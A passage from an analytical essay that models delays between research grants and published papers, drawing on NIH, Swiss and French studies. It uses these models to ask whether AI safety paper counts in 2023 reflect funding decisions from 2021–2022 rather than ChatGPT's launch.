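The last term, the covariance, is zero if the stages are independent, and an analyst can add the variances alone only when it is zero. It is positive if the same grants tend to be slow at both stages, as when a complicated project needs a longer investigation and longer legal checks. In the example, if the same 40% of grants were slow at both stages, the mean total would still be six months, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) would rise from 3.5 months to 4.9.

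The covariance can also be negative. If a student's course starts on 1 September, each extra week the funder takes to pay shortens the wait for term by a week, and the total doesn't change. Correlated delays also occur in epidemics. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) compares the time between two infections with the time between the two patients' first symptoms. These intervals have the same average but usually different variances, because some of their parts are correlated.

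One slow stage can account for most of the total delay and nearly all of its variation. If three independent stages have standard deviations of one, one and six months, the total delay has a standard deviation of 6.2 months. Removing all the variation from the first two stages would only reduce that to six months.

### Three illustrative totals

The table adds up the time each stage takes for three kinds of grant, up to the first preprint. Each cell gives a minimum, a typical and a long value in months, with totals rounded to the nearest month. Figures marked with an asterisk are assumptions, and the others come from times that funders have published.

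| Stage | Small grant to a researcher already at work | New hire at a US nonprofit | New doctoral student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.25 / 1 / 3* | 1.25 / 2.5* / 6.5 | 1.25 / 2.5* / 6.5 |
| Payment | 0.25 / 0.75 / 2* | 0.25 / 0.75 / 3 | 0* / 0* / 0* |
| Wait until work starts | 0* / 0* / 1* | 3* / 6* / 12* | 8.5* / 14.5* / 20.5* |
| Start of work to first preprint | 3* / 6* / 12* | 3* / 8* / 18* | 6* / 18* / 24* |
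| Total from the start of evaluation | 4 / 8 / 18 | 8 / 17 / 40 | 16 / 35 / 51 |
| Total from the decision date | 3 / 7 / 15 | 6 / 15 / 33 | 15 / 33 / 45 |

For the small grant, the minimum evaluation time is the week that Open Philanthropy once gave for small or urgent cases, and the typical evaluation time is the LTFF's median response time. The minimum payment time is five business days, because Open Philanthropy told applicants to its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme that it generally could not process a grant faster than that, however urgent. The typical payment time is the 2024 median for individuals and US nonprofits.

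For the other two grants, the evaluation times come from the ranges Coefficient Giving describes as usual, plus one or two weeks for internal approval. The typical value assumes a two-month investigation. The long payment time for the nonprofit is the lower end of the range Open Philanthropy stated for especially complicated cases.

The waits before work starts are less certain. The three-month estimate for a new hire allows two months to choose someone and one month for their notice period. The twelve-month estimate allows for a failed hiring round. The doctoral waits assume that the grant creates an extra place, that applications close on 15 December and that students start on 1 September. The funder can pay during that wait, so payment adds no further delay. A fellowship for students already admitted to a university would start much sooner, but most of those students would have started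 their doctorates without it.

The minimum totals are possible only if every stage of a grant goes as fast as it can. The typical totals are probably too low, because some of the figures added to get them are medians. The long totals are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary slow one, since few grants are slow at every stage. A nonprofit that recruits while it waits for a decision would finish sooner than the table suggests.

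Fixed dates can make the total delay longer than the sum of the stages. A funder that began to evaluate a new doctoral place on the day ChatGPT came out could not have finished, at the usual speed, by 15 December 2022, so the student would have started in September 2024. The first preprint would have appeared in March 2025 at the earliest, 27 months after the launch, compared with the table's minimum of 16.

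Even experts can badly misjudge long delays. Hamilton's *Estimating Lengths and Orders of Delays in System Dynamics Models* gives the example of a 1971 agreement that changed the exchange rates between major currencies. Experts expected most of the effects to work through within two years, but later research put the time closer to five.

### The distributed-lag equation

The table follows one grant at a time. A field's output in any year comes from many grants of different ages, and a distributed-lag model adds up their contributions:

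output(t) = Σ w(k) × funding(t − k)

Here t is the period whose output the analyst wants to explain, such as 2023. The delay k is a number of periods, so funding(t − k) is the amount funders committed k periods before t. The weight w(k) is the output that each unit of funding produces after exactly k periods. The symbol Σ means adding up w(k) × funding(t − k) for every k from zero to the longest delay.

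Hamilton explains the equation using the example of mailed letters. If 20% of letters arrive after one day, 50% after two and 30% after three, the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Today's deliveries are 0.2 times the number of letters mailed yesterday, plus 0.5 times the number mailed two days ago, plus 0.3 times the number mailed three days ago. Each weight is the probability that a letter takes the corresponding number of days, so the weights add up to one.

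With funding, the weights also convert money into papers, so their sum is the number of papers that a unit of funding eventually produces. The textbook chapter *Distributed Lag Models* shows that this sum is also the long-run effect of a permanent one-unit increase in funding.

*The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) found that a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation led to about one additional article in each of the three years after the year of funding. The weights w(1), w(2) and w(3) are therefore each about one article per grant. Suppose the other weights are zero, although the effect may last longer. Suppose also that an agency that has long made ten grants a year starts making twenty in year 1.

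| Year | Grants made | Additional articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 |

The agency doubles its grants once, but the number of articles rises for three years in a row.

The equation uses the same weights for every year, which is reasonable only if the process stays the same. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) offers some support for this assumption. Publications from older US federal grants rose rapidly after the grants began and then peaked, and the pattern was very similar across grant years. AI safety funders have been less stable. A queue at the LTFF or a departure at Open Philanthropy changes the weights for that year's grants.

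The weights are hard to estimate from the field's own records, partly because funding in neighbouring years tends to move together. A short record also leaves out earlier spending that still affects output, as Pakes and Griliches point out in *Estimating Distributed Lags in Short Panels*.

### A jump in funding on 1 January 2022

A worked example shows how slowly output can respond to a sudden change in funding. Suppose that funding jumps on 1 January 2022 and stays at the higher level. No grant produces anything for the first six months. After that, each grant that has not yet produced its result has the same chance of doing so every month, and the wait averages 12 months. This additional wait follows an exponential distribution, in which short waits are the most common and a few are very long. The mean total delay is 6 + 12 = 18 months. These figures are invented, but the mean lies between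 the table's typical totals for a small grant and for a doctoral student.

From month 6 onward, the share of the extra output that has arrived by month m is:

share = 1 − e^(−(m − 6)/12)

Here "extra output" means the eventual increase in papers per month. Half of that increase has occurred when e^(−(m − 6)/12) equals one half, so m = 6 + 12 ln 2, or about 14.3 months. That falls in March 2023.

| Date | Months since the jump | Share of the increase |
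|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2022 | 6 | 0% |
| 1 December 2022 | 11 | 34% |
| 10 March 2023 | 14.3 | 50% |
| 1 July 2023 | 18 | 63% |
| 1 January 2024 | 24 | 78% |
| 1 January 2025 | 36 | 92% |

Half of the increase arrives well before the mean delay of 18 months, because a minority of very slow grants pulls the mean up.

Annual totals make the coincidence with the product launches look stronger. If the field had been publishing 100 papers a year and the jump doubled its funding, it would publish about 111 papers in 2022, 162 in 2023 and 186 in 2024. The largest rise by far would come in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, even though funding had not changed since January 2022.

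The timing depends on how the delay is distributed as well as on its mean. Hamilton shows that several stages in a row produce a later and more concentrated response than a single stage with the same mean. If the 12-month delay consisted of four independent exponential stages averaging three months each, its standard deviation would be six months instead of 12, and output would reach the halfway point in about June 2023 instead of March.

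### Forward and backward delay

An analyst can measure these delays forward, by following all the grants of one month until they produce papers, or backward, by tracing all the papers of one month to their grants. In a growing field, the two methods give different answers. *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers* (Park, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines forward and backward delays this way for epidemics, where the events are infections and symptoms.

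Suppose that a funder makes 100 grants in 2021 and 200 in 2022. Each grant leads to one paper, half of them after one year and half after two. In 2023, the 2022 grants produce 100 papers and the 2021 grants produce 50, so two thirds of that year's papers took one year, although only half of all papers are that fast. The average delay is 18 months when measured forward from the grants, but 16 months when measured backward from the 2023 papers. The backward average is shorter only because the funder made more grants in 2022 than in 2021.

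The same reasoning gives an exact formula for the exponential example. Let d be the minimum delay and λ the rate of the exponential part, so that this part averages 1/λ months. Funding grows at a continuous rate g. At any moment, the amount of output that comes from money of age a is the product of two quantities:

- the amount of funding a months ago, which is proportional to e^(−ga)
- the fraction of funding that produces its result after a months, which is proportional to e^(−λa) once a is greater than d, and zero before that

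Multiplying them gives e^(−(λ + g)a). This is another exponential distribution with the same minimum but a faster rate, λ + g, so:

mean age of the money behind current output = d + 1/(λ + g)

In the example, d is 6 months and λ is 1/12 per month. If funding doubles every year, g is (ln 2)/12, or about 0.058 per month. The exponential part of the backward delay then averages about 7 months instead of 12, and the mean age of the money is about 13 months, compared with a forward mean of 18. The minimum is still six months, because money more recent than that has not yet produced results.

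| Funding, year on year | Forward mean, months | Backward mean, months |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 18 | 11.7 |
| Doubles | 18 | 13.1 |
| Grows by half | 18 | 14.5 |
| Stays level | 18 | 18 |
| Falls by a quarter | 18 | 22.8 |

When funding falls, the bias reverses. Slow results from earlier, larger budgets make up more of the output, so the money behind it looks older. The formula also assumes that funding has changed at a constant rate for a long time, which is rarely true of a field with a few large funders.

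Britton and Scalia Tomba obtain the same result for a simple epidemic model, in which the backward rate equals the forward rate plus the outbreak's growth rate. In their model, treating backward intervals as forward ones would overstate the growth rate by 50–100% if each patient infects 1.5 to 2 others. Park and colleagues also found large errors in practice, with early estimates from pooled Chinese COVID-19 data understating the number of people each patient infected by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6.

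Citations follow a similar pattern. In *The Time Dimension of Science*, Yin and Wang (2017) attribute much of the disagreement in fifty years of research on citation age to a mixture of two methods, looking back from the citing paper and looking forward from the cited one. The results of the two methods are related through the growth of science. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* likewise found that exponential growth in the number of physics articles strongly skewed the ages of citations.

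The forward delay is used to predict when a new grant will produce results, and the backward delay is used to estimate the age of the money behind existing work. In the example, output on 1 July 2023 has an average funding date at the end of May 2022. Subtracting the forward mean instead would put that date in January 2022, about five months too early. The opposite mistake is to trace a year's papers back to their grants and use the average delay to forecast when new grants will produce results. That forecast would be too early.

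*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends using forward delays where possible and correcting them for right truncation. It warns against also correcting for growth, because early in an outbreak the two corrections together can overestimate the delay. For grants, this means starting with every grant a funder awarded in a period and keeping in the data those that have not yet produced a paper.

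### Dating a cause from a bend in output

Smooth growth doesn't reveal the delay. If funding has doubled every year for a long time, output also doubles every year, whether the delay is one month or three years. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (2026) proves this for competing variants of a disease. A delay lowers an exponential curve but doesn't change its growth rate. In the example, output would be at about 42% of its level with no delay, but the shortfall wouldn't be visible in the curve. Only a change in the growth rate can help to date a cause.

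Even then, subtracting the average delay can give the wrong date. In the step-change example, output starts to rise in July 2022. Moving the whole curve back by the mean delay of 18 months would make funding appear to rise gradually from January 2021, a year before it actually jumped. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* describes the same problem with counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. Shifting a curve doesn't make it less blurred, and the error grows when delays are long and variable. Deconvolution is a mathematical method for removing the blur, but it works well only if the analyst already knows the distribution of delays.

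Different funding patterns can also produce nearly the same output. Suppose that funding had risen steadily from July 2021 to July 2022 instead of jumping on 1 January 2022. By January 2023, output would have made 37% of its increase, compared with 39% after the jump, and it would have reached the halfway point about two weeks later. The gap would have been largest in July 2022, when the gradual rise would have produced about 11% of the increase and the jump none. With a few hundred papers a year, random variation could easily hide a gap of that size.

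A visible bend therefore gives a range of possible dates for its cause. Suppose an analyst sees output halfway through a rise on 10 March 2023 and believes a single jump in funding caused it. If the minimum delay could be anything from 3 to 9 months and the exponential part of the delay could average 6 to 18 months, the halfway point would come between 7 and 21 months after the jump. The jump could then have happened between late May 2021 and early August 2022. The range would be wider if funding had risen gradually.

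If paper output has clearly started to rise by July 2022 and no grant can produce a paper in under six months, the grants behind the first part of that rise were made in January 2022 or earlier. Their earliest possible date is harder to establish, because some grants take years to produce a paper and the first few extra papers may have been too few to notice.

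## Measured delays from grant to paper

The research times in the three illustrative totals were mostly assumptions, but researchers have measured the delay from grant to paper in other fields. They traced grants to papers using records from public funders in the United States, Switzerland and France, and reported delays from about one year to more than six. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted.

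### One year or six

The largest study, *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s* (Riley, Bibb and colleagues, 2020), covers 27,016 new grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 2008 and 2014. It measured the time from each project's start date to the first article linked to the grant in PubMed, an index of medical literature. The mean was 15.2 months. These grants typically last five years, and only 655 (2.4%) had no article by the end of that period. The table gives the mean delay in months for different kinds of research.

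| Kind of research | Behavioural and social science | All other fields |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | 22.4 | 13.6 |
| Neither people nor animals | 18.7 | 12.4 |
| Animals | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| People | 25.2 | 19.2 |
| Clinical trials | 28.4 | 20.8 |

French hospital research took about five times as long as the NIH average. In *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme*, Decullier, Huot and Chapuis (2014) studied projects that hospitals had submitted to a national programme in 2000. Eight to ten years later, they asked the lead investigators what had happened. Investigators answered for 366 projects, of which 185 had started. The median time to publication was 6.33 years (95% confidence interval 4.74 to 7.59), apparently counted from the start of the project. The interval is so wide because only 131 projects had usable dates.

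Clinical research is slow because doctors have to recruit patients, and trouble recruiting was the main reason French projects stopped early or were still running. But NIH's clinical trial grants had their first article after only 21 to 28 months, so clinical research being slow explains only part of the gap between the French and NIH results. The French team asked whether the project itself had led to a paper, while Riley and colleagues counted any article that listed the grant. The French median also accounts for projects that had started but not yet published. Counting only papers from the project itself gives slower results in the United States too. In an earlier analysis that Riley and colleagues cite, only 46% of NIH-funded clinical trials had been published within 30 months of finishing.

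Funding had no detectable effect on how quickly the French projects published, but it had a large effect on whether they started. Of the projects the programme funded, 90% started, compared with 40% of the rest.

### Papers that the grant did not cause

A peer-reviewed paper that comes out one month after a grant starts cannot be a result of it, because four weeks is too short to do the research, write it up and get it through review. The researchers almost certainly submitted the paper before the project began and added the grant to the acknowledgements later.

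In the NIH data, Riley and colleagues found 15,983 articles, 3.5% of the total, that came out before the project they were linked to had started. They removed these, but the shortest remaining delay was still one month. Investigators can list a grant on any article, however loosely related, and doing so gives the funder results to report.

The spread of the delays also suggests that many first articles came very early. Outside behavioural and social science, the mean delay was 13.6 months and the standard deviation was 13.8. The two are equal in an exponential distribution that starts at zero. If the delays followed one, the median would be 9.4 months, and more than a third of grants would have had an article within six months. Some research is that fast, but many of those articles probably reported work that began before the grant.

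Removing only the articles that predate the grant still leaves later papers from older projects, which can make the measured delay too short. Suppose a laboratory publishes a paper from its older projects every four months and lists its newest grant on each one. The first paper to list a new grant will then appear within four months of the grant, and after two on average, even if the project it funds takes three years or fails.

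Measuring the time to the first paper makes crediting errors worse, because a single wrongly credited paper can change a grant's result. Suppose ten grants each produce their first paper after 24 months, but four are also credited with an older paper in month 3. The measured average would be 15.6 months instead of 24. NIH grants had an average of 17 linked articles each, so there were many chances for this error.

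One partial remedy is to ignore papers from the first few months and check how much the measured delay depends on the cutoff. A six-month cutoff would remove most journal articles that were already under review, but some older work would still be counted. It would also discard real results from researchers who started before the grant arrived.

### Subtracting what would have appeared anyway

A better remedy is to compare funded researchers with similar applicants who were turned down. Heyard and Hottenrott (2020) did this in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, the Swiss study that supplied the weights for the earlier distributed-lag example. From 20,476 applications, they paired each funded researcher with a rejected applicant in the same field and year who had a similar record and similarly rated proposals. Both groups should publish papers from older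 projects at about the same rate, so the difference between the groups is closer to what the money added.

The funded researchers published more in each of the next three years. In a separate regression, the average researcher published 4.6 articles a year without a grant and 5.6 with one. NIH grants have 17 linked articles on average, but Heyard and Hottenrott cite a comparison of NIH applicants in which a grant led to only about one additional publication over five years. Many rejected applicants presumably found other money, which would shrink the difference between them and the funded applicants, but most papers that list a grant would probably have appeared without it.

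Preprints also rose slightly in the first year. Heyard and Hottenrott describe the increase as about one preprint, but they seem to have misread their own figures. The difference of 0.053 they report is between logarithms, so it means a rise of about 5% in a quantity close to one. Their regression shows 30% more preprints for lead investigators, which is roughly a tenth of a preprint because researchers in the sample averaged only 0.4 preprints a year.

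The Swiss design is better at measuring how much funding adds than how soon it adds it. Heyard and Hottenrott counted a researcher as funded in every year of a grant, so an additional article "one year after funding" may come from a grant that is already in its third year. They also assumed that money has no effect on publications in the year it is spent, and they stopped at three years partly because follow-up grants would confuse the results after that. The steady extra article a year is therefore weak evidence about how the effect of funding is spread over time.

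*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* follows all the papers from each grant for longer, including 14 years for grants that began in 2011. Within two years, about half of the NSF grants had produced at least half of their eventual papers, compared with about a third of NIH grants. Average output was highest two to four years after the grant began.

Most papers can still be to come when half of the grants have produced half of their papers, if small grants finish early and productive ones continue for years. A grant that leads to two papers reaches its halfway mark with the first, while a grant that leads to forty needs twenty.

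About 35% of the NSF grants had reached the halfway mark within one year, which is fast for work that includes recruiting students, doing research and getting through review. The links between grants and papers came from acknowledgements, so older work probably accounts for some of the speed here as well.

### What carries over to AI safety

Computer science is the field closest to technical AI safety, so a figure for it would be more useful than any of these, but PubMed can't provide one. Social Science Space's *NIH*, a commentary on the NIH study, notes that computer scientists value conference presentations more than journal articles. The NSF results are the closest available, since computing was the agency's largest field by number of awards from 2023 to 2025, but the 2011 figures combine all fields, from computing to chemistry.

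AI safety grants should lead to papers faster than medical grants, for several reasons. Most experiments on AI systems need no patients or animals, so the best comparison in the NIH data is the 12.4 months for grants that involved neither. AI safety authors usually post a preprint, which saves at least the three or four months of conference review. Many projects are also short. The two papers traced to the 2022 MATS award appeared nine and 13 months after it.

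Other differences could make the delay longer for AI safety. The NIH delay is measured from the start of the project, so it leaves out the time spent on evaluation and payment. NIH applicants usually have a laboratory already, and reviewers expect preliminary results, so part of the research is done before the project officially starts. A newcomer with a first grant from the LTFF may have neither a laboratory nor any results. And if older papers account for much of the NIH speed, the true delay for medical research is longer than 15 months.

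Renewals are harder to deal with because papers from the previous term continue to appear, and the first may come out the day after the grant is renewed. The measured delay is then close to zero and meaningless. Riley and colleagues avoided most of this problem by including only new grants. AI safety has far fewer grants, so leaving out renewals would exclude much of the money. An alternative is to measure from the first grant in a series, though this gives the delay from the original decision to support the work, not from the decision to continue it.

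General support for an organisation has a similar problem, since any paper by its staff could count as a result. *Toward the Assessment of Scientific and Public Health Impacts* (Liebow, Phelps and colleagues, 2009), a study of US asthma research, found that about 75% of the papers acknowledging the funder cited its large grants to research centres, which paid for several projects and shared facilities at once.

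The NIH mean matches the illustrative total of 15 months from decision to preprint for a new hire at a nonprofit. This is mostly coincidence, because the NIH delay is measured from a later starting point and ends at a journal article. The medical studies support a delay of a year or more for new projects, but they don't show whether AI safety's average is closer to 10 months or 20.

### An attempt with AI safety's own data

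In July 2026, a LessWrong post compared AI safety's funding with its papers and concluded that money and attention are systematically mismatched, with one often following the other by years. Its author compiled 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including foundings, grants and major papers, and sorted them into 18 research directions. The grants totaled $764 million.

To measure attention, the author searched arXiv for phrases associated with AI safety and counted each matching paper once, by its posting date. The counts were 351 in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. Separate searches covered individual research directions, such as interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally).

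In the post's data, interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its $1.04 million in recorded grants would predict at the field's average rate of papers per dollar, while governance had fewer than its funding would predict. These comparisons use totals for the whole period, so they don't measure the delay between grants and papers. The interpretability ratio would be the same if every paper had appeared a year before the money or five years after it.

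Large gaps in the grant records also affect the ratio. The $764 million comes from only 79 entries. By *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s count, Coefficient Giving alone made almost three times that many AI safety grants in 2025. Some charts include yearly totals for Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, but these don't show which research direction the money supported. The records also omit what AI companies spend on their own researchers, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind did much of the best-known interpretability work. The factor of 37 therefore probably reflects unrecorded funding more than neglect by funders.

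Some of the amounts are announced budgets, which are as hard to date as multi-year grants. Canada's AI safety institute, for example, appears with its full five-year budget of 50 million Canadian dollars.

The paper counts also have problems. Searches for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers, found 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The method had become standard in building commercial products, and most of those papers had little to do with safety grants. Searches for "agent foundations", a mathematical approach to AI safety, found almost nothing before 2024, although research on it began more than a decade earlier. A delay calculated from those counts would mainly measure how long the phrase took to become common. Searches of arXiv also undercount governance research, because policy institutes often publish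 on their own websites.

The author acknowledged many of these limits, recommended relying on the combined count instead of the separate searches, and described the causal explanations as interpretation. The combined count records how quickly the number of preprints grew, but it can't be used to date the decisions behind them.

### Ten yearly points

A more formal approach would be to estimate the weights by fitting the distributed-lag equation to yearly funding and paper counts. The LessWrong dataset lists Open Philanthropy's total spending for each year from 2015 to 2024, which gives ten data points.

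If the longest delay in the equation is three years, the first usable year is 2018, because earlier years lack a full funding history. That leaves seven of the ten years of output for estimating five parameters, which are the four weights for delays of zero to three years and a constant for papers that would have appeared without the funder.

| Longest delay, years | Usable years | Numbers to estimate |
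|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |

With a maximum delay of four years, the equation would normally fit the data perfectly even if it were wrong, just as a straight line fits any two points.

The similarity of funding in neighbouring years makes the estimates even less precise. Suppose the equation has only two weights, for money one year old and money two years old. Let r be the correlation between the two funding series, and let s be the standard error that each weight would have if the series were uncorrelated. Then, for series that vary by the same amount:

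standard error of the sum of the weights = s × √(2/(1 + r))

standard error of the difference between them = s × √(2/(1 − r))

If r is 0.95, which is easy to reach when funding grows steadily, the standard errors are about 1.0s for the sum and 6.3s for the difference, which is the quantity that matters for measuring delay. The regression therefore estimates how many papers a dollar eventually produces about six times as precisely as it distinguishes a one-year delay from a two-year delay.

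A sudden change in funding would lower the correlation, and the Open Philanthropy series has one. The total for technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI for general support. The regression's estimate of the delay would therefore depend heavily on how the number of papers changed in the few years after one unusual grant.

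Analysts can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming a shape for the weights. For example, they can set the weight for the first calendar year to zero and assume that each later weight is a fixed fraction ρ of the one before:

w(k) = w(1) × ρ^(k − 1), for k of one year or more

Only w(1), ρ and the constant have to be estimated, however long the delays are. This makes the estimates much steadier, but the formula always puts the largest effect in year one, so the regression can't detect a true peak in year three. A curve that rises and then falls would allow for a later peak but add at least one more unknown.

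A stricter version takes the whole shape of the delay from another field, for example from the NSF grants whose output peaked after two to four years. The regression then estimates only how many papers each dollar produces. This can be sensible for forecasting, but the delay is assumed, so the regression adds no evidence about it.

Monthly data would add little information. When the trend is smooth, twelve monthly totals are barely more informative than one yearly total, and a single large grant can make up most of a month's funding.

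### When money follows attention

Another problem, which more years of data would not fix, is that funders respond to research as well as produce it. The asthma study linked 161 grants to 2,057 papers over about 30 years. During the 1990s, the number of papers rose before the largest increase in funding. Liebow and colleagues suggest that early studies may have made a convincing case for more money. Publications rose sharply again after the increase, with a lag.

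An outside event can also increase both funding and publications. In 1997, President Clinton ordered US agencies to address environmental risks to children's health, which led NIH to expand its research on asthma and other childhood conditions. A rise in papers soon after the order could reflect the new money, or researchers turning to a subject that had become prominent. ChatGPT could likewise have increased both funding for AI safety and researchers' interest in it.

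When a funder gives more to a field because it is already attracting attention, a regression can make it look as if the money produced the papers. Suppose the number of papers in a field grows by half every year for reasons unrelated to funding, with 100 in year 1, 150 in year 2, 225 in year 3 and about 338 in year 4. A funder gives $1 million for every ten papers published the year before, so it spends $10 million in year 2 and $15 million in year 3. Each $1 million is followed a year later by 22.5 papers. A regression would fit these figures perfectly with a one-year delay, even though the money had no effect.

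AI safety funders respond to existing work. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 research areas, and papers already published in those areas presumably helped its staff choose them. Funders also look at applicants' earlier papers, so the most active researchers tend to receive the most money.

One check is whether next year's funding helps predict this year's papers. Funding can't pay for work finished before anyone expected the money, so a strong relationship would suggest that funders follow research or that both have a common cause. With ten yearly data points, though, this test is as imprecise as the regression.

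### Following grants to their papers

The NIH and Swiss studies avoid much of this by working with individual grants or applicants. An analyst could do the same for AI safety by taking every grant a funder made in a given period, including those that led to nothing, recording the application and decision dates, and then looking for the papers.

Studies usually link grants to papers through the papers' acknowledgements. Ihli's (2016) thesis on NSF-funded research, *Acknowledgement Lag and Impact*, proposed the term "acknowledgement lag" for the time between an award and the publication of a document that acknowledges it. She matched awards to papers from a five-year period, so an average lag over those papers is a backward delay, measured from each paper back to its award.

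The São Paulo Research Foundation in Brazil requires authors to cite a grant number in a standard format that begins with the year they submitted the proposal, according to *On predicting research grants productivity* (2021). This makes it easy to match papers to grants and application years. If AI safety funders adopted such a format, anyone could estimate the delay from application to paper without access to a funder's files.

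Many papers omit funding acknowledgements when funders don't enforce them. In one database of British biomedical papers, about 64% named a funder, according to *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016). The share was 94% for articles in the journal *Cell*, but typically below 10% in economics, the social sciences and the humanities. AI safety includes both machine learning and policy research, so a study that relied on acknowledgements might cover the two very unevenly, and blog posts may have no acknowledgements to use.

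Asking grantees to list their papers fills some of the gaps. *Leveraging the Global Research Infrastructure to Characterize the Impact* (2025) found that a growing number of NSF awards have papers that grantees reported but whose records in the standard publication data don't acknowledge the award. However, NSF requires these reports only while an award is active, typically for three years, so they can miss the slowest papers. *From Funding to Findings (FIND)* (2025), an open database that links NSF awards to publications, notes that most awards have no public outcomes report and that existing reports rarely identify papers clearly.

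The analyst also has to correct for right truncation. The São Paulo researchers left out new grants so that every project had at least three years after its end in which to publish. This is simple but discards the newest evidence. Survival analysis, which Riley and colleagues and the French team both used, includes recent grants for as long as there are data on them.

Suppose a funder has made 100 grants, all at least a year old, and 20 produced a preprint in their first year. Of the other 80, 40 are not yet two years old. Of the 40 older ones, 20 produced a preprint in their second year. Survival analysis multiplies the 80% chance of having no preprint after the first year by the 50% chance of still having none after the second, which gives 40%. So an estimated 60% of grants produce a preprint within two years. Simply counting the grants with a preprint so far would put that figure at 40%.

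The LTFF's 263 grants from 2022–23 would be enough for a useful start. If half of them had led to a paper by a certain date, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The fund also rejected several hundred applications in the same period, and the applicants who came closest to getting a grant could serve as the comparison group. The public record leaves out some of the grants and nearly all of the rejections, so the fund or its grantees would have to take part.

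## Does the output of 2023 reflect decisions made in 2021 and 2022?

Without a study that traces AI safety grants to the papers they funded, the evidence on 2023 comes from yearly counts and the dates of decisions, deadlines and product launches. These dates show that ChatGPT did not cause some of the year's results and probably caused others. For most research papers, the dates are not enough to tell whether ChatGPT was a cause.

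### What grew in 2023

The number of papers roughly doubled. The table's preprint count comes from the LessWrong dataset's search for AI safety phrases on arXiv, and its conference count comes from a project that used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Year | Preprints with AI safety phrases | Safety papers at the three conferences |
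|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 31 |
| 2022 | 427 | 48 |
| 2023 | 890 | 101 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 370 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 744 |

Both counts grew faster in 2024 than in 2023. Part of the 2023 rise at conferences occurred because the conferences accepted 32% more papers of all kinds that year. If safety papers had kept their 2022 share of accepted papers, there would have been 64 in 2023 instead of 101.

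A much broader count shows fast growth before ChatGPT. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a machine learning model to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety, including algorithmic fairness. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that the number of articles grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, or about 33% a year. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported growth of 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023. The two five-year figures are almost equal, so the percentage rise in 2023 was probably close to the one in 2018, unless ETO revised its older counts between editions.

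Headcount is harder to date. One researcher estimated that the field had about 400 FTE in 2022 (300 technical, 100 in areas such as policy and advocacy) and about 1,100 in September 2025 (600 and 500). There is no direct estimate for 2023, so any figure has to be interpolated. Growth by the same percentage every year gives about 560, and adding the same number of people every year gives about 630. Both methods assume steady growth, so neither can show whether ChatGPT affected headcount.

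The researcher's charts have a value for every year, but they appear to use a single staff number for each organisation from its founding onwards. That method would give the UK's AISI 50 technical staff in 2023, although it had only 23 technical researchers in February 2024. The estimate also covers only people at organisations known for AI safety work, so it leaves out many academics, as one commenter objected.

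The founding dates on the researcher's list of organisations are more useful:

| Year founded | Technical organisations | Non-technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

The number of new technical organisations rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and fell in 2023. New organisations for policy, advocacy and similar work became common later. The dates are approximate. For example, METR, which tests what AI models can do, is listed under 2023 but began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside another nonprofit. The list probably also misses organisations that closed early.

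### Decisions before and after the launch

The timeline shows the funding decisions and research deadlines closest to ChatGPT's launch.

| Date | Event | Time from ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opens a call for applications | 9 months before |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy's awards for MATS and for doctoral fellows | 7 to 8 months before |
| 28 September 2022 | ICLR 2023 deadline | 2 months before |
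| 24 October 2022 | Applications close for the winter MATS cohort | 5 weeks before |
| 10 November 2022 | The Future Fund's staff resign | 20 days before |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 26 January 2023 | ICML 2023 deadline | 57 days after |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 104 days after |
| April 2023 | The UK government launches a £100 million AI taskforce | 4 to 5 months after |
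| 17 May 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 deadline | 168 days after |
| 3 July 2023 | Research begins for the summer MATS cohort | 7 months after |

Awards from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, don't show an obvious jump in 2022. One compilation puts its technical safety grants at $81.7 million in 2021, and another puts all its AI safety grants at about $73 million in 2022. Ajeya Cotra's estimate for technical safety alone in 2022 was only about $25 million, so the compilations must define the category differently, which makes the comparison rough.

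Awards from 2021 could still pay for work in 2023. One of them gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI about $11 million over five years.

### The FTX Future Fund's grants

The FTX Future Fund was the clearest new source of money in 2022. According to its own update (FTX Future Fund, 2022), it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million.

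| Route | AI grants | Amount | Usual time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 60 | $11 million | 72 hours |
| Open call | 15 | $5 million | About two weeks |
| Chosen by staff | 1 | $5 million | Not published |

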